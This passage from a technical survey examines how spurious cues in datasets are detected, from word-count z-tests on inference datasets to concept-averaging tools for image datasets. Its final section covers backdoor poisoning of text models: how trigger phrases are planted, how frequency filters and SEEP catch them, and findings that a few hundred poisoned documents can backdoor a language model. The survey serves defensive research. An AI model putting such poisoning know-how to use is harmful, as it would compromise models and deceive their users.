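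Word counts could reveal a cue even when it appeared in a small share of sentences. The five top words for contradiction in SNLI each occurred in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, so an analyst who compared prevalence between classes would have seen differences of at most about three percentage points. But the training set has about 183,000 contradictions, so even 0.1% is about 180 sentences, and these words were not rare in the sense used here.

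Other papers have used a smoothing constant smaller than 100, or none. For a dataset of clinical sentences, *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) describes adding 50 and dropping words that occur fewer than five times. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) used no smoothing. They kept words with a purity of at least 80% and sorted them by frequency, reasoning that frequency may be a better guide to a word's effect on overall performance. In their sample of SNLI, so few words qualified for entailment that the top ten included "consuming", with 10 occurrences and a purity of 80%. About one in 300 unrelated words with 10 occurrences would reach at least that purity by chance, and there are thousands of words to test.

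### Competency problems and the z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, wanted a single test that accounted for both purity and the number of occurrences. They assumed that language tasks are competency problems, in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so every word should occur equally often with each label. The word "amazing" is associated with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge the review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including ones that most people would call genuine.

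Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased pool and, on finding a particular word with one of two labels, throws the example back with probability r. The word's purity for the other label then becomes

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, this is 52.6%. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't bring it back to 50% but makes the imbalance easier to detect, so larger datasets have more words with a statistically significant correlation.

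The test measures how far a word's purity p̂ lies from the label's share of the dataset, p₀, compared with the variation one would expect by chance in n occurrences:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI. At the 1% significance level, about 280 words would pass by chance for each label. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested, keeping the chance of even one false alarm for a label below 1%. Many more words passed than an analysis of purity would suggest. Some of the highest-scoring words were very common and only slightly imbalanced, such as "for" and "to" with the neutral label and "there" with entailment.

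### The detection floor

The correction has a price for rare words. Suppose an analyst tests 30,000 words in a dataset with three balanced labels. The corrected level is 0.01/30,000, or about 3.3 in ten million, which corresponds to a one-sided threshold of z = 4.97. For a word that occurs with only one label, p̂ is 1 and the formula reduces to

z = √(2n)

A word with 10 occurrences has z = 4.5 and stays below the threshold, even with a purity of 100%. A word with 10,000 occurrences and a purity of 36% has z = 5.7 and passes.

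By this formula, a word whose occurrences all carry the same label needs at least 13 occurrences to pass. But the z-statistic relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small counts. The exact binomial probability that all n occurrences carry a given label by chance is (1/3)ⁿ, which first falls below the corrected significance level at n = 14. A word with fewer occurrences therefore can't pass the exact test, however much it affects a model.

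Solving the formula for p̂ gives the purity that a more common word needs, 1/3 + 2.34/√n:

| Occurrences | Minimum purity to pass |
|---|---|
| 10 | impossible |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |

The minimum number of occurrences also depends on the number of labels, because a cue's occurrences are less likely to all share one label by chance when there are more labels. With 30,000 candidates, the exact minimum is 22 occurrences for two labels, 14 for three, 4 for sixty and 3 for a thousand. The marching band in the ImageNet example, with 13 images that were all fire trucks, would pass easily. So would the ten photographs that Yang and colleagues put back in their NICO++ trials. The criticism that counting misses rare cues is therefore wrong about this kind of test on a dataset with many classes, unless the analyst also sets a high cutoff for how often a cue must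 occur. It applies more to tasks such as inference and sentiment, which have two or three labels.

### CKBP v2

In practice, analysts often also exclude words that occur too rarely. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) built an evaluation set of about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, each linking two events by a relation such as cause or intention. Experts marked each statement plausible or implausible. To check whether single words gave the answer away, Fang and colleagues ran the z-test with a Bonferroni correction for 3,852 words. They left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and 83 words passed the significance threshold. They concluded that the set has relatively few artifacts and that these matter little because they are infrequent.

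Their reason for the cut-off is that words with fewer than 20 occurrences are not statistically significant. This is true for the "implausible" label but not for "plausible". Only about 22% of the statements are plausible, so a run of plausible ones is much less likely by chance than an equally long run of implausible ones. By the exact binomial calculation, a word that appears only in plausible statements needs 9 occurrences to pass the test, and one that appears only in implausible statements needs 53. (The z formula is a rough approximation here and gives 6 and 75.) The cut-off therefore excludes some words that would have passed for "plausible". It makes no difference for words that appear only in implausible statements, because they cannot pass with so few occurrences anyway. The count of 83 includes only words that the test could detect, and the number of rarer giveaways is unknown.

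### What the floor protects against

The usual defence of a strict threshold is that a list full of coincidences is useless. If 30,000 words unrelated to the label each occurred exactly ten times, one or two would be expected to occur with only one label by chance. An analyst can't tell from the count whether such a word is a coincidence or one that annotators tend to use in contradictions. Gardner and colleagues asked whether the people who made the dataset were biased, and for that question it is reasonable to leave the word off the list until there is more evidence.

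However, the floor depends partly on the choice of statistical procedure. A standard alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the words that pass, rather than the chance of any false alarm. If 3,000 of the 30,000 words passed at a 1% rate, the threshold for a single word would be 0.001, and a word with perfect purity would need only 7 occurrences to pass.

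More importantly, a coincidence in the data can still affect a model. The test checks whether the correlation would be likely to appear again if the same people wrote more examples. But a network trains only on the existing examples, where the word goes with the label whether or not anyone intended it. A correlation that is a false alarm for someone studying annotators may therefore be a real cue for the network, as with the pattern that Yang and colleagues added to images at random.

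Counting can also flag a word that does little harm, because z-scores don't measure harm. At a fixed purity, z grows with the square root of the number of occurrences, so a common word can have a very high score even if a model could gain almost nothing from it. With balanced labels, the "never" that Mulchandani and Kim added to 100 contradictions would have a z of about 14 whether the examples were easy or hard.

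### Do models use the words that pass?

Gururangan and colleagues found some early evidence that inference models use such cues. They split the SNLI test set into examples that a classifier given only the second sentence got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three inference models was right on 93.4% of the first group and 72.7% of the second. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the cues may not explain all of this difference.

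For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, gave a trained model each word as its only input, and recorded the probability it assigned to that label. On SNLI, the average probability was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input and that a model may treat it differently in a sentence. They used only words that occurred at least 20 times, so the experiment supports the claim that z-scores find cues that models learn, but it did not test whether models also learn cues from rarer words.

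In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested models on whole sentences. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. A model that has not learned this correlation should be about as accurate on test examples where "nobody" appears with an unusual label as on those where it appears with the usual one. Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label and compared accuracy on these two groups of examples. For RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and on QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, the difference was too large to attribute to chance (p-values of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ or less).

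On a third dataset, QNLI, the result depended on the model. Three RoBERTa models gave p-values between 0.0057 and 0.053, which is weak evidence of bias, while a smaller network trained from scratch on the same data gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹. The word counts were the same for all four models, as they were for BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI.

### Whether single words are the right target

Gardner and colleagues' assumption drew several replies. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where reviewers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, and the z-test does not distinguish between them. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious in the causal sense, and it is the one likely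 to fail with reviewers who dislike pizza.

Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. In his toy grammar, negated and plain sentences are equally common and equally likely to be positive, so neither "isn't" nor "delicious" indicates the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. In this model, a causally spurious cue must correlate with the label, but a correlated word isn't necessarily spurious, which is another reason to have someone who knows the task judge the words that pass.

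In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) similarly distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for predicting it. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The word "not" is necessary in "The differential will not grow", because a reader needs it to tell whether the sentence contradicts the one before. A model should use "not" together with its context, and goes wrong only if it uses the word alone. Under the definition used here, the director's name is a spurious concept and "not" is at best a borderline case, although both could have high z-scores.

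Another objection is that counting single words misses cues that come from combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every word has z = 0. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well doesn't solve the problem, because if every combination of words is equally common with each label, the model has nothing left to learn from.

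Serrano and colleagues saw something like this in real data. They reweighted SNLI's training examples to even out the labels for 3,866 words that each occurred at least 100 times. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a random sample of word pairs. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias. An analyst who extends the z-test to pairs also has more candidates to correct for and fewer occurrences of each, since pairs are rarer than the words in them.

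### Recent uses

Analysts still use word counts of this kind, sometimes on text that language models wrote. Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 86% to 96% of the time on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. In GPT-4's version, "swimming" occurred 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. Using ten words, a simple classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the generated datasets. These cues are so common that almost any count would find them. Analysts can also run the test before a dataset is finished. *Jamp* (2023) describes applying Gardner and colleagues' method to automatically generated Japanese sentences and changing the vocabulary and templates to remove words that correlated with a label.

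In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) shows how much the ranking of cues depends on how the score weights frequency. Local mutual information, an established variant of PMI, multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together. For contradictions in SNLI, it ranks "man is" (56,721 occurrences, 36% purity) above "a cat" (1,718 occurrences, 85% purity). When Román Jaimes replaced the count with its logarithm, "nobody is" moved from sixth place to first and "man is" dropped out of the top fifteen.

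By this formula, a pair that occurs 10 times, always in contradictions, would score about 2.5, well above "man is" at roughly 0.8. But the fifteenth-highest pair scores 6.44, and a pair that occurs under only one label needs about 350 occurrences to reach that. Román Jaimes used the twenty highest-scoring pairs to choose sentences for a language model to rewrite with a different label, then trained a model on the originals, the rewrites and a sample of the other data. The share of matched sentence pairs that the trained model got entirely right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. But the test pairs came from the ten highest-scoring word pairs, so the improvement was measured only on common cues.

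Ravuru and Srivastava looked for patterns in preference data, where each record shows which of two answers to a prompt someone chose. In one subset, answers containing the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* had 3.6 times the odds of being chosen, which they attribute to noise in the labels for that topic and not to a general bias. In another subset, no pattern separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. They point out that such a subset may have no superficial cues, or it may have cues that their list of patterns could not express.

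## Average concept scores in image datasets

A photograph has no words to count, so scoring its concepts first requires software that identifies what it shows. Păduraru and colleagues criticize two methods of this kind, SpLiCE and Lg. Both use CLIP to estimate how strongly each image matches a concept, then combine those estimates over all the images in a class.

### How SpLiCE describes an image

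SpLiCE comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues. It turns an image's 512-number CLIP embedding into a short list of weighted words.

SpLiCE describes images with words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues built the vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, leaving out near-duplicates. This is the first step where a rare concept can be missed, because SpLiCE cannot use a word that is not in the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names like "red-breasted merganser", which one or two common words don't describe well, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly. Analysts can add other words too, but only for concepts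 they have already thought of.

CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of its embedding space. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an average image embedding from each image and an average concept embedding from each concept, then rescaling everything to length 1. Let z be the resulting image embedding and C a matrix with one column for each concept. SpLiCE looks for the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

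‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of concepts is from the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, an image usually keeps 5 to 20 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues want short lists because earlier research found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

The penalty is the second point at which a concept can disappear. If all the concepts were at right angles to one another, the solution would be

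wᵢ = max(0, cᵢ·z − λ)

With λ = 0.25, a concept whose similarity to the image is 0.30 would get a weight of 0.05, and one at 0.24 would get no weight. Real concepts overlap, so to get a weight, a concept must also match something the other concepts in the list leave unexplained. If a small marching band appears behind a fire truck, "marching band" might fall below the threshold, or "parade" might get the weight instead.

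The decomposition leaves out a good deal of the embedding. It kept much of CLIP's image classification accuracy, but its cosine similarity to the original embedding was often no higher than when the vocabulary was random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic, such as camera angle and lighting. But a linear probe has access to the whole embedding, so it could learn a cue from the part SpLiCE leaves out.

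### What the class averages found

To describe a class, Bhalla and colleagues decompose each of its images into weighted concepts, average the weights across the images, and look at the concepts with the highest averages. Their charts of ImageNet classes show the top seven. Averaging the weights and reading only the top of the list are the third and fourth points at which a rare concept can disappear.

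The method found several real correlations. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten highest-scoring concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women (about 12%) showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. In ImageNet, "lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images of monarchs contained purple flowers.

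In Waterbirds, "bamboo" had the highest weight of any concept among the training landbirds. These are its average weights by class and split:

| Class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbird | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The weights follow the backgrounds closely. About 95% of landbirds in the training set are on land, compared with half in the validation set. From training to validation, that share falls by a factor of 1.9 and the "bamboo" weight by a factor of 2.0. Among waterbirds, the share on land is ten times as high in the validation set as in training, and the weight is eleven times as high. Bhalla and colleagues found similar agreement in a set of car photographs, where the weights for "yellow" and "convertible" generally followed the share of such cars from year to year.

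A class average therefore estimates prevalence reasonably well, which makes it a poor way to find something rare. The 56 training waterbirds on land are 5% of their class, and "bamboo" averages only 0.0007 across that class, so nobody reading the top concepts for waterbirds would notice it. Yet these 56 images are among the 240 counterexamples whose removal more than halved worst-group accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment.

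Bhalla and colleagues also checked whether a classifier used the land concepts. They trained a linear probe on SpLiCE's weights and then set the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" to zero. The probe's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. The averages had therefore led them to a spurious concept that the probe had learned, but this concept was very common. Among the correlations for which they give a count, the swimwear one is the least common, at 12%.

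### How averaging dilutes a rare concept

The fire truck example shows the size of the effect. As before, the class has 1,300 images, 650 with a street and 13 with a marching band, in a dataset of 1.3 million. Suppose that SpLiCE gives "street" a weight of 0.05 and "marching band" a weight of 0.2 in each image where they appear, and that it mistakenly detects a marching band in 65 images of other classes.

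| | Street | Marching band |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight among fire trucks | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Average weight in all other classes | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| Difference | 0.0225 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 10 | 200 |

The band's weight is four times the street's in the images where it appears, but its class average is less than a tenth of the street's. The difference and the ratio rank the two concepts in opposite order, as prevalence and purity do.

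Like purity, the ratio tends to be high for coincidences. If SpLiCE mistakenly assigns a word to five images in five different classes, the word's ratio in each class is about 250, higher than the marching band's. A word assigned at random to 100 images has a ratio of at least 10 (the ratio for "street") in about 95 classes. With 1,000 classes and 15,000 concepts, there are 15 million ratios, and the highest would mostly come from mistakes like these.

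The analyst could add a small constant to both averages before dividing, much as Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to their word counts. With a constant of 0.001, the five-image word's ratio drops to 1.2, but the marching band's also drops, to 3.0, and "street" is ahead again at 7.4.

The average also depends on the size of the class. The band's weights add up to 13 × 0.2 = 2.6, however many other fire trucks there are, so the average is 0.002 in a class of 1,300, 0.0002 in a class of 13,000, and 0.00002 in a class of 130,000. "Street" stays at 0.025 as long as half of the new pictures show one. Collecting more fire trucks without bands makes the band harder to find. This matters when the model's reliance on the band doesn't fall at the same rate. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, reliance on a noisy cue does fall at that rate, but a cue with little noise has nearly the same effect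 at a frequency of 0.1% as at 10%.

Small errors that affect a whole class can also outweigh a rare concept. In the ImageNet class "kimono", the seventh-highest concept was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. If such an error adds 0.01 to a concept's score in every image of a class, that alone raises the concept's average by five times the marching band's average.

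### Lg: from captions to keywords

*Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias* (Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki, 2024) presents a method that Păduraru and colleagues call Lg. The method uses BLIP, an image-captioning model, to caption every training image. It then merges the captions for each class into one text and prompts GPT-4 to extract "a list of predominant keywords" from it.

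CLIP then checks the keywords, since some of them, such as "bird", fit every class. For a keyword k and a class c, let S(k, c) be the average similarity between the keyword and the images of that class. The class-specificity score is

S(k, c) − average of S(k, c′) over all other classes c′

Zhao and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring keywords per class for Waterbirds and CelebA, and one per class for a set of coloured digits. For the waterbird class, the five were "beach", "lake", "water", "seagull" and "pond". Without the CLIP check, the list was "biological species", "bird" and "beach".

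Zhao and colleagues set no minimum number of occurrences, but asking GPT-4 for predominant keywords has a similar effect. If 13 of 1,300 captions mention a marching band, GPT-4 is unlikely to list it as predominant, and a keyword that isn't listed gets no CLIP score. The captions may also omit a cue entirely. Zhao and colleagues note that captioning models rarely mention hair length, for example, so their method would have trouble finding a correlation between hair length and gender. Large classes are also a practical problem. CelebA has 138,503 training images of people who are not blond, and at ten words per caption that comes to about 1.4 million words, far more than GPT-4 could read at once when they did this work. They don't describe how they shortened or divided the text. If they took a sample, they would have lost many rare words.

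A rare keyword that reached the CLIP check would be diluted as it is in SpLiCE, and its average score would probably be noisier. SpLiCE gives most concepts a weight of exactly zero in most images, but CLIP's raw similarity is almost never exactly zero, so every image contributes to the average whether or not it contains the concept. If a marching band raises an image's similarity to the keyword by 0.1, then 13 such images raise the average of a class of 1,300 by 0.001. A slight difference in how much fire trucks in general resemble the word "marching" could easily change the average by more than that. SpLiCE's penalty may delete a faint concept, but it also removes much of this background similarity.

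Zhao and colleagues tested Lg only on datasets with a common cue. In the digit dataset, each digit had its own colour in 95% of its training images. In Waterbirds, the cue was the background. In CelebA, where the task was to classify hair as blond or not, 94% of the blond people were women. These tests show that Lg finds an obvious cue and gives it a readable name, but they don't show whether it would find a cue present in only 1% of images.

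### Common Sense Bias Modeling

Counting captions does not have to mean averaging. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, also work from captions, but they score each pair of concepts with a correlation coefficient. They extract noun phrases such as "a big smile", convert them to embeddings and group similar ones into clusters, so that "beaming smile" and "wide smile" count as one concept. They then record for each image whether its caption contains a phrase from the cluster. For two concepts, let a be the number of images with both, b and c the numbers with only one of them, and d the number with neither. The phi coefficient is

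φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

φ is 1 if the two concepts always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. When both are rare in the dataset as a whole, φ is roughly the square root of the product of prevalence and purity. For fire trucks, φ is 0.10 for the marching band and 0.065 for the street, so the rare concept scores higher. The criticism of averaged scores does not apply to φ in the same way, although φ, like the other methods, relies only on frequencies.

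A cut-off can still exclude rare concepts. *Common-Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (2024), the extended version of the paper, lists the correlated pairs for CelebA and for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and every listed pair has a φ of at least 0.05 in absolute value. With a cut-off of 0.05, a concept with perfect purity would need to appear in just 4 of the 1,300 fire trucks. In a dataset of 160,000 images with two equal classes, it would need to appear in about 400. It would pass a significance test with far fewer, so the cut-off on φ would determine whether it was included. Class size affects φ less than it affects an average, because φ falls with the square root of prevalence. If the class grows a hundredfold and the support stays the same, φ falls about tenfold.

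These calculations assume that the captions mention the concept. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 of their caption-based concepts with MS-COCO's object labels and found an average agreement of only 0.545, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on which concepts correlate with each other was higher, at 0.781, though both figures have wide margins of error. They conclude that the method works for the dataset as a whole but not for individual images, since mistakes in single captions matter less when there are many captions. Such mistakes matter more for a concept with only 13 images. If the captions leave out half of the marching bands, φ drops from 0.10 to about 0.07, and a slightly rarer concept would fall below the cut-off.

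The clustering can also hide a concept by merging it with a more common one. Zhang and colleagues control this by capping the distance between phrases in a cluster, normally at 1. When they raised the cap to 5, "man" and "woman" merged into a cluster for people, and the correlation between men and eyeglasses in CelebA disappeared.

A person then has to sort the list, because most strong correlations are harmless, such as "bathroom" with "toilet" at 0.42. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to see whether the remaining correlations affected predictions. A television classifier was right on 72.6% of images in its worst group, those with a chair but no television, compared with an average of 89.3% over all the groups. Stronger correlations did not always have larger effects. "Cat" is slightly more correlated with "keyboard" (φ = 0.073) than with "couch" (φ = 0.062), but a cat classifier's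 accuracy on its worst group was 2.4 percentage points below the average when they grouped the images by keyboards and 8.6 points below when they grouped them by couches.

### ConceptScope

All of these methods rely on a vocabulary or captions, so they can find only concepts that someone has put into words. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) avoids this limit by finding concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild CLIP's embeddings from a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Each unit tends to respond to one kind of content, such as a sandy beach. GPT-4o describes each unit from the images that activate it most, but the descriptions are only for human readers, and the analysis does not use them.

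The autoencoder itself can also miss rare concepts, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction over the whole collection. A unit that responded only to 13 images out of 1.3 million would improve that accuracy very little. Choi and Lim trained their autoencoder on ImageNet and recommend training a new one for data that look very different, such as medical images.

For each concept in a class, they first cover the part of the image that activates it and measure how much CLIP's match with the class name changes, then repeat the test showing only that part. Concepts that strongly affect the match count as part of the class, and the rest are context. They then average each context concept's activation over the class and call the concept a bias if its average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts. This left an average of 2.45 bias concepts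 per class across the datasets they examined.

The rule uses only a concept's strength within the class, not its purity, so it can flag "street" for fire trucks but would almost certainly not flag "marching band". Dilution is also worse than in SpLiCE, because an image's activation is itself an average over a grid of 16 × 16 patches. A band that fills 5% of the picture in 1% of the images contributes only a two-thousandth of its local activation to the class average, while a beach that fills half of the picture in 75% of the images contributes 750 times as much. The rule is good at finding correlations like the one Choi and Lim report in ImageNet, where about 75% of leatherback sea turtles are on beaches.

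The paper's main benchmark measures how many of the ten test images that most strongly activate a suspected bias really contain it, which is different from measuring the ability to find rare concepts. The result was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA. On versions of NICO++ with class-context correlation strengths of 75, 90 and 95 (higher is stronger), it was 72.9%, 73.1% and 74.0%. The result hardly changed over this range, but the range doesn't include the much lower prevalences at which counting is supposed to fail.

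### Looking at images instead of averages

In their main experiments, none of these four groups hid a concept of known low prevalence in a dataset and measured how often their method recovered it. The arithmetic of averaging gives good reason to expect that SpLiCE, Lg and ConceptScope would miss such a concept if an analyst read only the highest averages. But averaging is an optional last step. SpLiCE and ConceptScope first score each concept in each image, and those scores remain available afterwards.

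In the swimwear case, Bhalla and colleagues plotted how the weights for "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" were distributed over the individual images of men and women. Such a plot can distinguish a concept with a weight of 0.2 in 1% of the images from one with a weight of 0.002 in all of them, even though both have the same average. Choi and Lim's benchmark likewise searches for the ten images with the highest activation, so the number of other images without the concept would not matter.

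An analyst could search these tails systematically. For each concept, they would count the images whose weight is above some threshold and test whether one class has a disproportionate share of them. Because this turns image scores back into counts, the significance tests for words would apply. After correcting for 15 million concept-class pairs, four images would be enough if all four belonged to the same class and the dataset had 1,000 classes of equal size. The marching band, with 13 images, would pass easily.

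How well this works depends on how often the software reports things that are not there. If it finds all 13 bands but also reports one in 0.1% of the images without any, about 1 false report would fall among the fire trucks. The class would then have 14 reports where chance predicts 1.3, and the band would still just pass. If the software falsely reports a band in 1% of images, the class would have about 26 reports where chance predicts 13. An excess that large has a probability of about one in a thousand, so about 15,000 of the 15 million pairs would be expected to show one by chance.

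A detector can look accurate on a balanced benchmark and still wrongly report a concept in 1% of the images that lack it. Choi and Lim tested how well single units of their autoencoder identified labelled objects, textures, backgrounds, facial features, emotions and actions. The average F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 and 0.43 for two methods based on captions. The attributes tested had enough labelled examples to choose the best unit and threshold for each. If a concept occurs in only 13 of 1.3 million images, a detector that found all 13 but also reported the concept in 1% of the other images would produce about 1,000 false reports for each true one.

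## Trigger phrases and hidden bias in text training data

False detections are much less of a problem when the cue is a word or phrase, and backdoor triggers are close to ideal for counting. An attacker who can alter some of a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, it might classify any film review containing the trigger as negative.

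A trigger is a spurious concept because it plays no part in what makes a review negative. Its support is usually low, since attackers can rarely alter much of the data and don't want anyone to notice. Its purity is close to 100%, because the altered examples all carry the label the attacker wants, and a phrase that was also common in other examples would predict that label less reliably. Even so, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations.

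### Finding triggers with z-scores

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, looked for triggers with the z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues had applied to SNLI. They computed it for every word and label, picked out words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean score, and deleted the training examples that paired such a word with that label. A second filter did the same with grammatical structures, and a third version applied both filters in turn, all without training a model.

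They tested the filters on film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets (OLID), news topics (AG News) and question-answering pairs (QNLI), with 11,916 to 108,000 training examples each. They poisoned 20% of each training set with one of three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, or an unusual sentence structure. BERT models trained on the unfiltered data gave the attacker's label for 96% to 100% of the test inputs that contained the trigger.

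The word filter caught nearly all the examples with a rare-word or fixed-sentence trigger on all four datasets. With both filters applied, the success rates of these two attacks were within 1.5 percentage points of their rates against a model trained on clean data, which sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. On SST-2 and QNLI, the word filter kept the attack's success rate below 10% even when the trigger words were already common in the dataset.

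With rare-word triggers, the word filter discarded at most 3.6% of the clean examples. With the fixed sentence on SST-2, it discarded 24.6%, presumably because the sentence consisted of ordinary words that many clean reviews also contain.

A cue in 20% of the data is not rare, so He and colleagues also tested lower rates on two of the datasets. They used the sentence-structure trigger, which is harder for a word filter to catch because it doesn't depend on any single word.

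| Share of training set poisoned | SST-2: poisoned examples missed | SST-2: clean examples discarded | QNLI: poisoned examples missed | QNLI: clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 17.1% | 18.7% | 0.4% | 20.6% |

SST-2 and QNLI have identical figures for 5% and 10%, which looks like a copying error. Another table in the paper repeats the missed shares for QNLI, so the SST-2 figures are the doubtful ones.

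At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter missed many more poisoned examples on SST-2 but no more on QNLI, and it discarded about a fifth of the clean data on both. It cut the attack's success rate from 75.6% to 38.2% on SST-2 and from 87.1% to 4.4% on QNLI. Two rival methods, which search a trained model's internal representations, missed 99.3% and 71.8% of the poisoned examples on QNLI at this rate. Here, counting did far better than model-based detection at the lowest rate tested, which is the opposite of what the criticism of counting implies.

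However, 1% is still about 670 examples in one dataset and 1,000 in the other. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs n times and always with the same label has z = √n. The z-scores of words unrelated to the label have a standard deviation of about 1, so such a word must occur at least 18², or 324, times to reach a cut-off of 18 standard deviations. In a significance test on 30,000 words, it needs only 22 occurrences. The higher cut-off is useful because many ordinary words in film reviews correlate significantly with praise or blame, and a filter that deleted every review containing one would leave little data. He et al. found that lower cut-offs caught more poisoned examples but discarded more clean ones.

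Removing most of the poisoned examples may also not stop the attack. On AG News, the combined filter removed about 93% of the examples with the sentence-structure trigger. About 1,500 poisoned examples remained, or 2% of the filtered data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

### Cues spread over many words

Counting does much worse when the cue has no fixed wording. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the word filter against an attack that substitutes synonyms, so the signal lies in a combination of substitutions. At a 20% poisoning rate, the filter missed 82% of the poisoned examples on SST-2, 46% on OLID, 36% on AG News and 24% on QNLI. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time on every dataset.

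Their alternative, SEEP, starts by training a model on the poisoned data. Models tend to become overconfident on poisoned examples, so SEEP averages

1 / (1 − p)

over the training epochs, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This is 10 when p is 0.9 and 1,000 when p is 0.999, so it separates the very easiest examples from those that are merely easy. SEEP takes the top 1% as a starting set. It then repeatedly adds the nearest neighbours of these examples in the model's internal representation, and stops when the new ones no longer resemble the starting set.

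SEEP missed between 0.25% and 9.5% of the examples poisoned with synonyms. At a 1% poisoning rate, SEEP reduced the attack's success from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. The paper does not report how well the word filter worked against this attack at that rate.

SEEP also has a limit on how rare the poisoned examples can be. If they make up only 0.25% of the data and the search starts from 1% of the data, at least three-quarters of that starting set must be clean, and the search will spread from the clean examples too. He et al. did not test poisoning rates below 1%.

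### A fixed number of documents

Attackers may need far less than 1% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, and half of these models got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or twice that amount. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

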